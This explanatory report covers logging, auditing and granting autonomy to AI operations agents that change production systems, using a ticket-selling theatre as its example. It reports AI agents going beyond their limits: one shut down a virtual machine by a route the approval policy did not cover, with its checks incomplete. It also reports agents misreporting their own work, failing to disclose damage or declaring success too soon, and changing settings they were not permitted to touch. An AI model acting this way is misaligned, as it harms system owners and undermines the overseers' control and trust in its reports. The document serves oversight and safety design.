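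Linking the agent's conversation to CloudTrail is harder because each agent's AWS session name stays the same, whatever it is investigating. If the theatre's agent is working on slow checkouts and failed refunds at the same time, the name doesn't show which investigation needed the password. The engineer has to match times and parameters, which is manageable for one call but not for hundreds. Logs can't always be joined even if they contain an identifier with the same name, as Microsoft warns customers about the correlation ID in several of its logs.

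The database log shares no identifier with CloudTrail. The program that requested the password at 22:59 is probably the one that logged in at 23:00, but another program could have used the same password.

Replacing the stored password with a short-lived login token is safer, but it leaves even fewer records to match. A program creates the token on its own machine from its AWS credentials, so CloudTrail has no entry for it. A contributor to AWS's question-and-answer site, re:Post, explains that the database can identify only its own user, not the AWS role behind the token. AWS states in its documentation that neither CloudTrail nor CloudWatch, its monitoring service, logs these logins. That conflicts with AWS's *Amazon RDS now provides visibility into IAM DB Authentication metrics and logs* (2025), which announced CloudWatch metrics and error logs for them. The newer logs help mainly with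 failed connections, so they wouldn't identify who made a successful one.

The theatre can make the links itself. It should give each agent its own database login, since people or programs that share a login appear as the same user in the database's log. The tool that runs SQL can add the thread number to each command as a comment, which PostgreSQL then logs with the command. The tool has to do this automatically, because a model might forget the number or write the wrong one.

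If the theatre builds its own agent, it can use an AWS label called source identity. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains that a program sets this label when it takes on a role. The label then appears with every AWS action in that session, carries over if the program takes on another role, and can't change. The theatre could open a new session for each incident and use the incident number as the source identity.

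### When the agent uses an engineer's account

Suppose a coding agent on an engineer's laptop had deleted a server from the command line. CloudTrail would show the engineer's role but not that an agent was involved, because the command went directly to AWS with the engineer's credentials. The theatre couldn't tell from CloudTrail whether to retrain the engineer or restrict the agent. The agent's log on the laptop might show which of them deleted the server, but the agent can edit files there.

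When an agent makes a call through one of AWS's own MCP servers, the log entry includes the server's name, even if the agent uses an engineer's credentials. If the engineer connects a client such as Claude Code or Cursor through a browser login, AWS also logs the engineer's identity and the client's ID. Later calls include an identifier for that login session, so the team can trace each call to both the engineer and the client.

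If the theatre runs its own MCP server and that server adds a session tag, the tag appears in the log entry for assuming the role. An engineer can then use the session name to find the calls that followed. But because the server sets the tag, anyone who can change the server's code can remove or fake it. AWS adds the markers for its own MCP servers, and callers can't forge them.

The audit log in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, has a field called agentType. Microsoft says that any value except "notAgentic" indicates that an agent was involved. An agent using an engineer's login would presumably still appear as an ordinary user. Alerts may also miss properly labelled agents. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing rules don't cover the new values until someone updates them.

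When Azure SRE Agent uses an administrator's permissions, the cloud log entry probably names the administrator. The team then needs the approval in the agent's session log to show that the administrator authorized the command but didn't type it.

### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

An agent asked to explain the deletion generates a plausible answer that may be false. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback, and agents in Wang and colleagues' simulations and the nine-database experiment often failed to report the damage they had done.

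Azure SRE Agent automatically writes an "insight" after each investigation. Each insight includes a timeline of up to eight milestones and an evaluation of how well the agent did, according to Microsoft's *Review agent insights in Azure SRE Agent*. An engineer can use the timeline to find the right part of a long session, but eight milestones can't cover every step of an investigation with hundreds of tool calls. The insight might also repeat the agent's own mistakes. If the agent deleted data that it wrongly believed was test data, for example, it might describe the deletion as "removed test data".

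The log of tool calls is better evidence than the agent's own account, because the program around the model records what the model requested and what came back. The log can still miss effects. If the agent runs cleanup.py, the log may contain only the script's name, while the database log contains the deletions. When the records disagree about what happened to the data, the engineer should rely on the log of the system that carried out the command.

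None of the logs establishes why the agent chose an action. The engineer can infer the mistake from the list of reservations without email addresses, which the agent had read before the deletion. The theatre can test this explanation by giving the agent the same task in staging with some counter sales among the test reservations.

### Keeping the logs safe from the agent, and customers safe from the logs

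An agent that can edit a log can destroy the evidence of its own mistake, even by accident. An agent told to free up storage may treat old logs as disposable, as agents in Kaya and colleagues' experiment treated backups. The theatre should send its logs to a separate cloud account where the agent has no role. In the production account, it can use an organization-wide denial to stop anyone from switching off CloudTrail.

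Nobody can change or delete entries in Azure's activity log, but Azure itself deletes them after 90 days, so the theatre has to export any it wants to keep longer. Application Insights is an ordinary resource in the customer's account, so the agent's role must not include permission to delete it or change what it collects.

Full logs can also expose sensitive data. In the theatre's example, the agent's tool received the database password and the details of 300 customers, and the session log stores what tools return. An attacker who could read the logs might therefore get the password without access to Secrets Manager. Microsoft says the agent never keeps raw query results, but this seems to refer to its memory, not the event log. AWS's log entry for a call to its MCP server also has a field for the response.

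In its SageMaker example, AWS masks the arguments and results with asterisks. That protects the data but hides what the agent asked for, which an investigator may need. The theatre could instead log reservation numbers without names, and have a proxy supply the password so that the agent never receives it. It can keep complete tool outputs for a few weeks in a store that only two engineers can open, and keep the shorter record for a year. If a password does reach a log, the theatre should replace the password, since deleting the log entry won't remove every copy.

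### What auditors require

Auditors mostly apply rules that predate agents. The main one for a ticket shop is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which binds businesses through their contracts with banks and card companies. It requires authorized people to approve changes to production systems and separates production roles from development roles so that only reviewed changes go live. Businesses must also protect their audit logs from alteration and keep them for 12 months, with the latest three months ready to search. A theatre whose payment company handles all the card data must meet far fewer requirements.

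The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies listed in the United States to assess their controls over financial reporting. Auditors commonly check whether programmers can release their own code on systems that feed the accounts, though the law doesn't forbid it. SOC 2, an accountant's report on a company's controls, is voluntary unless a customer's contract requires it. European data protection law is binding and also limits logs, because a company may not collect more personal data than it needs or keep the data longer than necessary.

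Agents can make separation of duties look better than it is. If an engineer asks an agent for a change and then approves it, the record lists an agent as the author and an engineer as the reviewer, although one person controlled both steps. GitHub avoids this by not counting the requester's approval when a repository requires approval. The theatre needs the requester's name in its own records so that an auditor can check that someone else approved the change.

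Most guidance written specifically for agents is advisory. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, for example, is a set of recommendations from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on how organizations should identify agents, authorize them and trace their actions. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which covers separation of duties and the protection of logs, is mandatory for US federal agencies but optional for the theatre.

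### Alerts and automatic stops

A log doesn't stop anything unless a person or program acts on it, and by then it may be too late. Entries usually appear in Azure's activity log 3 to 20 minutes after an event, while the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

Alerts are more useful for damage that builds up slowly. If an agent emails 5,000 customers, one every three seconds, it needs more than four hours to finish. Someone who stops it after 20 minutes prevents 4,600 of the emails.

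The theatre should set an alert for any attempt to delete a database or change permissions, including attempts that fail. A refused deletion means a limit worked, but the agent may try another route next. Since March 2026, AWS (2026) has published measurements from its MCP server that customers can use to set alarms on errors.

An automatic stop has to run outside the agent's control and withdraw all of its access. An agent that logs in to AWS's MCP server through a browser gets an access token that lasts an hour and a refresh token that lasts up to 12 hours. An administrator can revoke the refresh token, but the agent may still be able to use its access token until it expires. Denying all actions to the agent's role works faster, because AWS checks permissions on each call. Neither step closes a database connection that is already open, so the automatic stop also has to disable the agent's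 database login and end its sessions.

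## When may an agent change production by itself during a live incident?

Holding an agent back during an outage can also prolong the outage. If the ticket shop fails at 3:47 a.m., the theatre loses sales every minute, and the repair may be a restart that takes 30 seconds. Microsoft's product documentation illustrates the delay with an engineer who investigates for five minutes, then spends another ten finding the right page in Azure's portal, confirming the change and checking that it worked. An agent could do most of the work in those last ten minutes almost immediately.

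A quick repair often doesn't need a full diagnosis. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a team can move work off a faulty machine before anyone knows which part has failed.

But an outage also makes a wrong repair more likely and more harmful. The monitoring may have failed too, and there may be no spare capacity to absorb a mistake. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of directing traffic away from a group of servers, which can be safe on an ordinary day but dangerous when the region is at its busiest.

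Some failures also keep themselves going. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulates one in which requests time out after 50 milliseconds and the application retries each of them up to 30 times. The retries alone keep the system overloaded after the original cause has gone. If the theatre's agent restarted one of its two servers during such a failure, all the retries would go to the other.

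The agent may also misidentify the cause of the incident. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates Claude as superhuman at reading logs but says it still struggles to tell causation from correlation.

### Three ways to divide the work

In the most cautious design, the agent proposes a repair and a person decides. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that went off for Amazon's Kiro team at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. An agent put a diagnosis and a recommended action on the ticket in 13 minutes and 35 seconds, and the engineer on call replied with one sentence. LegalZoom enforces this division in software. Its model has a tool for proposing a change to a record but none for making one, and a separate program applies the change after somebody approves it in Slack.

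In the second design, the agent starts a fixed procedure that engineers have already tested. Microsoft's network agents must do this for any write. Google's operations agent, AI Operator, picks a repair from a catalogue and sends it to a control plane called Actus. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Actus does a dry run, checks that the repair relates to an open incident, and looks for other changes under way. If the risk looks high, Actus sends the request to an engineer. AI Operator acts alone only on minor incidents.

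In the third, the agent writes its own commands within set limits. In its autonomous mode, Azure SRE Agent can run any Azure command that its role permits and Microsoft doesn't block. Microsoft presents this as an advantage over scripts, because the agent can restart an application in one incident and scale it up in another that looks the same. But this also means nobody can test every repair in advance.

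| Design | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, person acts | Brings in knowledge that isn't in the logs | Somebody has to be awake |
| Agent starts a tested procedure | Limits what a wrong diagnosis can cause | No help with a fault that has no procedure |
| Agent acts directly within limits | Can handle faults that nobody foresaw | The team can't test each repair beforehand |

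A team can use all three designs at once. The theatre's restart program follows the second, and its agent can still propose any other action.

### The virtual machine that the agent shut down

Azure SRE Agent had to complete five safety checks before deallocating a virtual machine (stopping it and releasing its hardware). Once, it had finished three of them when the logging service stopped working. The agent should have stopped and called a person. Instead, it recalled an earlier case in which deallocation had been safe, judged this one similar, and shut the machine down by a route that the approval policy didn't cover.

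Microsoft, which reported the incident, doesn't say what the machine was doing or whether anyone noticed. The agent had permission for the action, so the usual kind of narrower credentials wouldn't have helped. An ordinary program could have prevented the action by running the five checks itself and refusing to continue unless all five passed.

The agent's memory made the mistake possible. *The Agent that investigates itself* (sanchitmehta, 2026), a post from the same Microsoft product team, reports that old memory entries can become misleading when a service changes and that the team has no systematic solution. In Microsoft's 3:47 a.m. example, the fact that a restart worked last time is a reasonable clue, but it doesn't show whether the other server can carry the traffic tonight.

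Microsoft uses a guard outside the agent's reasoning to score each action before it runs. The guard considers the operation, the target and the evidence. Restarting a machine is less serious than deallocating it, a disposable test machine matters less than one that other services depend on, and confirmation that a host has stopped responding is better evidence than a check that never ran. Low-risk actions supported by current evidence go ahead, and the rest wait for a person.

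At the theatre, one command could get three different decisions:

| Command | Target | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart server 2 | Server 1 is healthy | An outside monitor and the server's logs agree that it has failed | Go ahead |
| Restart server 2 | Server 1 is already down | The same | Ask an engineer |
| Restart server 2 | Server 1 is healthy | The monitor hasn't reported for ten minutes | Ask an engineer |

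The guard shouldn't add the three scores, because a routine operation on a minor target could then make up for missing evidence. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents for networks and computer systems, proposes hard gates, where failing one blocks the action regardless of its other scores. Under that rule, the unavailable logs alone would have stopped the deallocation.

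Microsoft is still building the guard and calls it the least settled part of the design. In an August 2026 post, Microsoft says that every change to production requires a person's approval, but also that the new scoring already lets the agent take low-risk actions alone. The product offers customers the autonomous mode, so the approval rule may describe only Microsoft's own practice. But sanchitmehta reported in March that, for many internal teams, the agent could "autonomously investigate and mitigate" about half of incidents. Microsoft may have tightened the rule since then, or the figure may include repairs that somebody approved. Microsoft's documentation suggests letting the agent make repairs directly for trusted patterns and for systems outside production.

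### What companies report

The highest success rate comes from Microsoft's network operations. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) reports that agents resolved more than 90% of incidents with well-understood causes without human involvement. They acted unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of those actions affected customers. Malik works for Microsoft and doesn't say how many incidents there were. The 90% figure excludes unusual failures, which still go to engineers.

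Other figures are lower. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, reports that DualLane, another operations agent, had an agent-induced error rate of 7.1% after more than a year in production. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues report in *Introducing Devin Oncall* (2026) that their company's agent handled half of the incidents at AngelList from start to finish. The review cautions that every production result it found came from the operator that had built the agent, and that nobody had independently replicated any of them.

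An agent's success can also depend on preparation. sanchitmehta found that Azure SRE Agent did best where engineers had already written response plans and log queries for the type of incident. On new types of incident, its investigations addressed the real cause 45% of the time. The rate rose to 75% after the team gave the agent its source code, runbooks and notes as ordinary files. On-call engineers judged these results, which cover diagnosis but not repair.

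Many of the time savings that vendors advertise are also for diagnosis. AWS publishes these figures from users of its DevOps Agent, including two of Amazon's own businesses:

| Customer | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Amazon Ads | 33% less time to resolve an incident |
| Applied Data Finance | 9.07 hours to resolve an incident, down to 3.25 |
| Habby, a games company | About 2 hours, down to 20 minutes |
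| Audible | Faster than people alone in 81% of cases |

In most of these accounts, the agent finds the cause and engineers repair it. Amazon Ads has only begun experimenting with agents that make repairs. AWS chose the customers and describes no control groups, so easier incidents or better monitoring could explain part of the improvement.

In a controlled test at Google, Papapanagiotou and colleagues gave some responders an AI-written hypothesis about the cause of an incident, and the time to mitigate it fell by 10%. They also report a drop of about 44% with a different tool, which builds a dashboard for each incident, but they don't mention a controlled test of it. Because the tools differ, the gap between the two figures doesn't show how much uncontrolled measurements overstate the benefit. In both cases a person made the repair. None of these companies has published a controlled comparison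 of autonomous repair with repair by engineers.

### What repair benchmarks find

Researchers can break a copy of a system on purpose and see whether an agent repairs it. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) ran 3,000 trials on 20 such tasks, using ten combinations of model and agent program. The systems all had simulated users and included an online shop and a workplace chat service. An agent passed only if the service recovered while requests kept arriving, the repair survived a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent left protected data and unrelated settings alone.

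The best configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, passed about 64% of the time, and all configurations together passed 35%. The tasks target known weaknesses of leading models, so ordinary incidents should be easier. The failures are informative because many of them would look like successes at first:

| What went wrong | Failed trials, out of 1,948 |
|---|---|
| The repair didn't last | 782 |
| The agent declared success while the service was still outside its limits | 756 |
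| The agent changed a setting that the task didn't permit | 448 |

Some trials appear in more than one row. In the last group, most agents changed a part of the system that didn't have the fault. Others chose the right setting but changed it too much. Limits on which settings agents could change, and to what values, could have blocked many of these changes, but the fault would have remained.

Agents typically took only 3.3 minutes to make their first correct action. In 1,638 trials, they carried out every step of the reference repair, yet 672 of those trials still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered. In nearly all the others, it failed a safety check, most often because it had kept adjusting something that was already right. Agents that made no further changes after a full repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that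 made more changes. Some agents probably kept going because the system still looked unhealthy, so the extra changes may not explain the whole difference.

More reasoning improved the pass rate only slightly. Among the eight models with the same five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, while the average cost of a trial more than doubled.

Before letting an agent change production by itself, a team needs to know whether the agent's repairs survive a restart and whether it changes anything unrelated. SREGym, Clark and colleagues' benchmark, checks neither, according to Fu and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks. It counts a repair as successful if the fault is gone and the system is healthy. By that measure, agents using models from early 2026 mitigated between 40% and 79% of its 90 failures, and by October Rachleff and colleagues' product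 had solved every problem in a smaller version with 21 faults.

An agent can diagnose a failure correctly and still choose the wrong repair. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 302 incidents in a demonstration shop. Even when a method correctly identified both the faulty service and the type of fault, its repair was invalid 39.5% to 62.0% of the time. For example, restarting a service doesn't help if it can't look up another service's address. In Clark and colleagues' tests, however, agents that had misidentified the cause still repaired 22% to 62% of the failures, partly by trying again when the symptoms persisted.

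Databases seem especially hard for agents to repair safely. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a July 2026 benchmark in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults in live PostgreSQL databases, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

### Undoing a repair that fails

If the first repair doesn't work, an agent may try a second on top of it and leave the system harder to fix. STRATUS, the system that Chen and colleagues built, treats each attempted repair as a unit that it can reverse:

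1. It records the state of the affected resources and measures how bad the failure is. The severity is w₁A + w₂V + w₃L, where A is the number of alerts, V the number of broken service commitments, L the number of unhealthy machines, and the w's are weights.
2. It runs at most 20 commands, while no other agent may change anything.
3. It measures the severity again. If the figure is no higher than before, it keeps the changes. Otherwise, it reverses them in order.

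In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a bad software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the system returns to 15. They tested undo-and-retry on 13 problems with GPT-4o. The agent solved nine when it could undo and retry, three when it could retry without undoing, and two when it had only one attempt. The test was small and the model dates from 2024, but Clark and colleagues also credit undo-and-retry for STRATUS's high repair rate with a newer model.

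The rule protects customers less than it seems to. A repair may raise the severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, and customers are affected by the temporary increase. The severity formula also doesn't count lost data, so a change that emptied the orders table might clear every alert and be kept. STRATUS tries to prevent this by refusing any action it can't undo, but Chen and colleagues concede that their rules may not catch every destructive command.

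Restoring the agent itself carries a different risk. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent returned to an earlier checkpoint can repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments. If the theatre's agent issues a refund, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the refund, it may refund the customer again.

### When autonomy saves time

Suppose a correct autonomous repair ends an outage 10 minutes sooner than an engineer would, and a wrong one makes it 120 minutes longer. If e is the share of repairs that are wrong, the average saving in minutes is

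10(1 − e) − 120e = 10 − 130e.

The average time saved reaches zero when e is 10/130, or about 7.7%. Above that rate, autonomy makes outages longer on average. At DualLane's rate of 7.1%, the theatre would save 46 seconds per repair if every error added the full 120 minutes, though some of DualLane's errors were probably minor. Only errors that an engineer would have avoided count towards e, since people also choose wrong repairs.

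The limit depends heavily on how long the theatre would otherwise wait:

| Time saved by a correct repair | Error rate at which autonomy stops saving time |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes, with an engineer already at work | 7.7% |
| 30 minutes, with an engineer to wake | 20% |
| 240 minutes, with nobody on call until morning | 67% |

The last row is a reason to have somebody on call, because a theatre that lets an agent make the wrong repair two nights out of three has a staffing problem.

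An agent can also save time on average and still make a disastrous mistake. Suppose it makes 1,000 repairs and gets 20 wrong. The 980 correct ones save 9,800 minutes and the 20 mistakes lose 2,400, for a net gain of 7,400. Now suppose that one of the 20 closes the shop for five days, or 7,200 minutes, instead of two hours. The theatre still gains 320 minutes, but the closure might fall in the week when it sells most of the season's tickets. And if the mistake destroys orders that nobody can recover, counting minutes doesn't measure that loss.

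The theatre also cannot rule out such a mistake by watching the agent for a while. At 12 restarts a month, the agent would take just over three months to make its first 38. If all 38 are correct, the theatre can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 7.7%, provided that later incidents resemble the earlier ones. Showing in the same way that a disaster happens less than once in 1,000 repairs would take about 3,000 repairs without one, or about 21 years at the same pace.

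The theatre therefore needs a second limit that doesn't depend on the error rate. It should decide which losses it could not accept, such as a day without sales or any permanent loss of orders. The agent's permissions must then block every action that could cause such a loss, because a good record doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid those actions.

### Granting and withdrawing autonomy

An agent that restarts servers well may be bad at judging databases, so the theatre should grant autonomy for one type of action at a time:

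| Action during an incident | May the agent act alone? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Restart one server | Yes | The restart program's checks pass, and an outside monitor confirms the failure |
| Add servers | Yes, up to four | The database has room for more connections |
| Restore the previous release | After 38 correct proposals in a row | The errors began with the new release, which didn't change the database's structure |
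| Switch to the database's replica | No | An engineer has to check whether the latest orders have reached it |
| Change permissions, networks or the database's structure | No | An engineer approves each change |
| Delete data | Never | None |

A fixed program should check the conditions in the first three rows and refuse to act if it can't check one of them. After a repair, the same program should block further changes until the service has run under normal traffic for a set time. This wait would guard against two common failures in Fu and colleagues' trials, where agents declared success too soon or spoiled a correct repair. If a server needs three restarts in a week, the program should call an engineer, because the restarts are probably hiding a fault.

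Malik's system promotes agents based on five measures: how often they succeed, how long they take, how often they act unnecessarily, how often the system rolls back their changes, and how often engineers overrule them. An agent has to meet the threshold for every measure for a minimum period. If it starts failing at one category of incident, the system automatically moves it to a lower level for that category. If failures rise across all categories, every agent can go back to only giving advice.

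Google can also withdraw autonomy for a single request when Actus flags production as abnormal. In a large outage, its engineers can press a "Red Button" that pauses repairs in progress, blocks new ones or withdraws autonomy from agents everywhere.

One harmful repair should be enough for the theatre to suspend the agent's autonomy for that type of action until an engineer has found the cause. Autonomy should also lapse when the theatre changes the agent's model, tools or instructions, because the 38 correct proposals were, in effect, made by a different agent. During a suspension, the agent keeps investigating. It wakes the engineer on call with its evidence and a proposed command, and the engineer decides whether to run the command.
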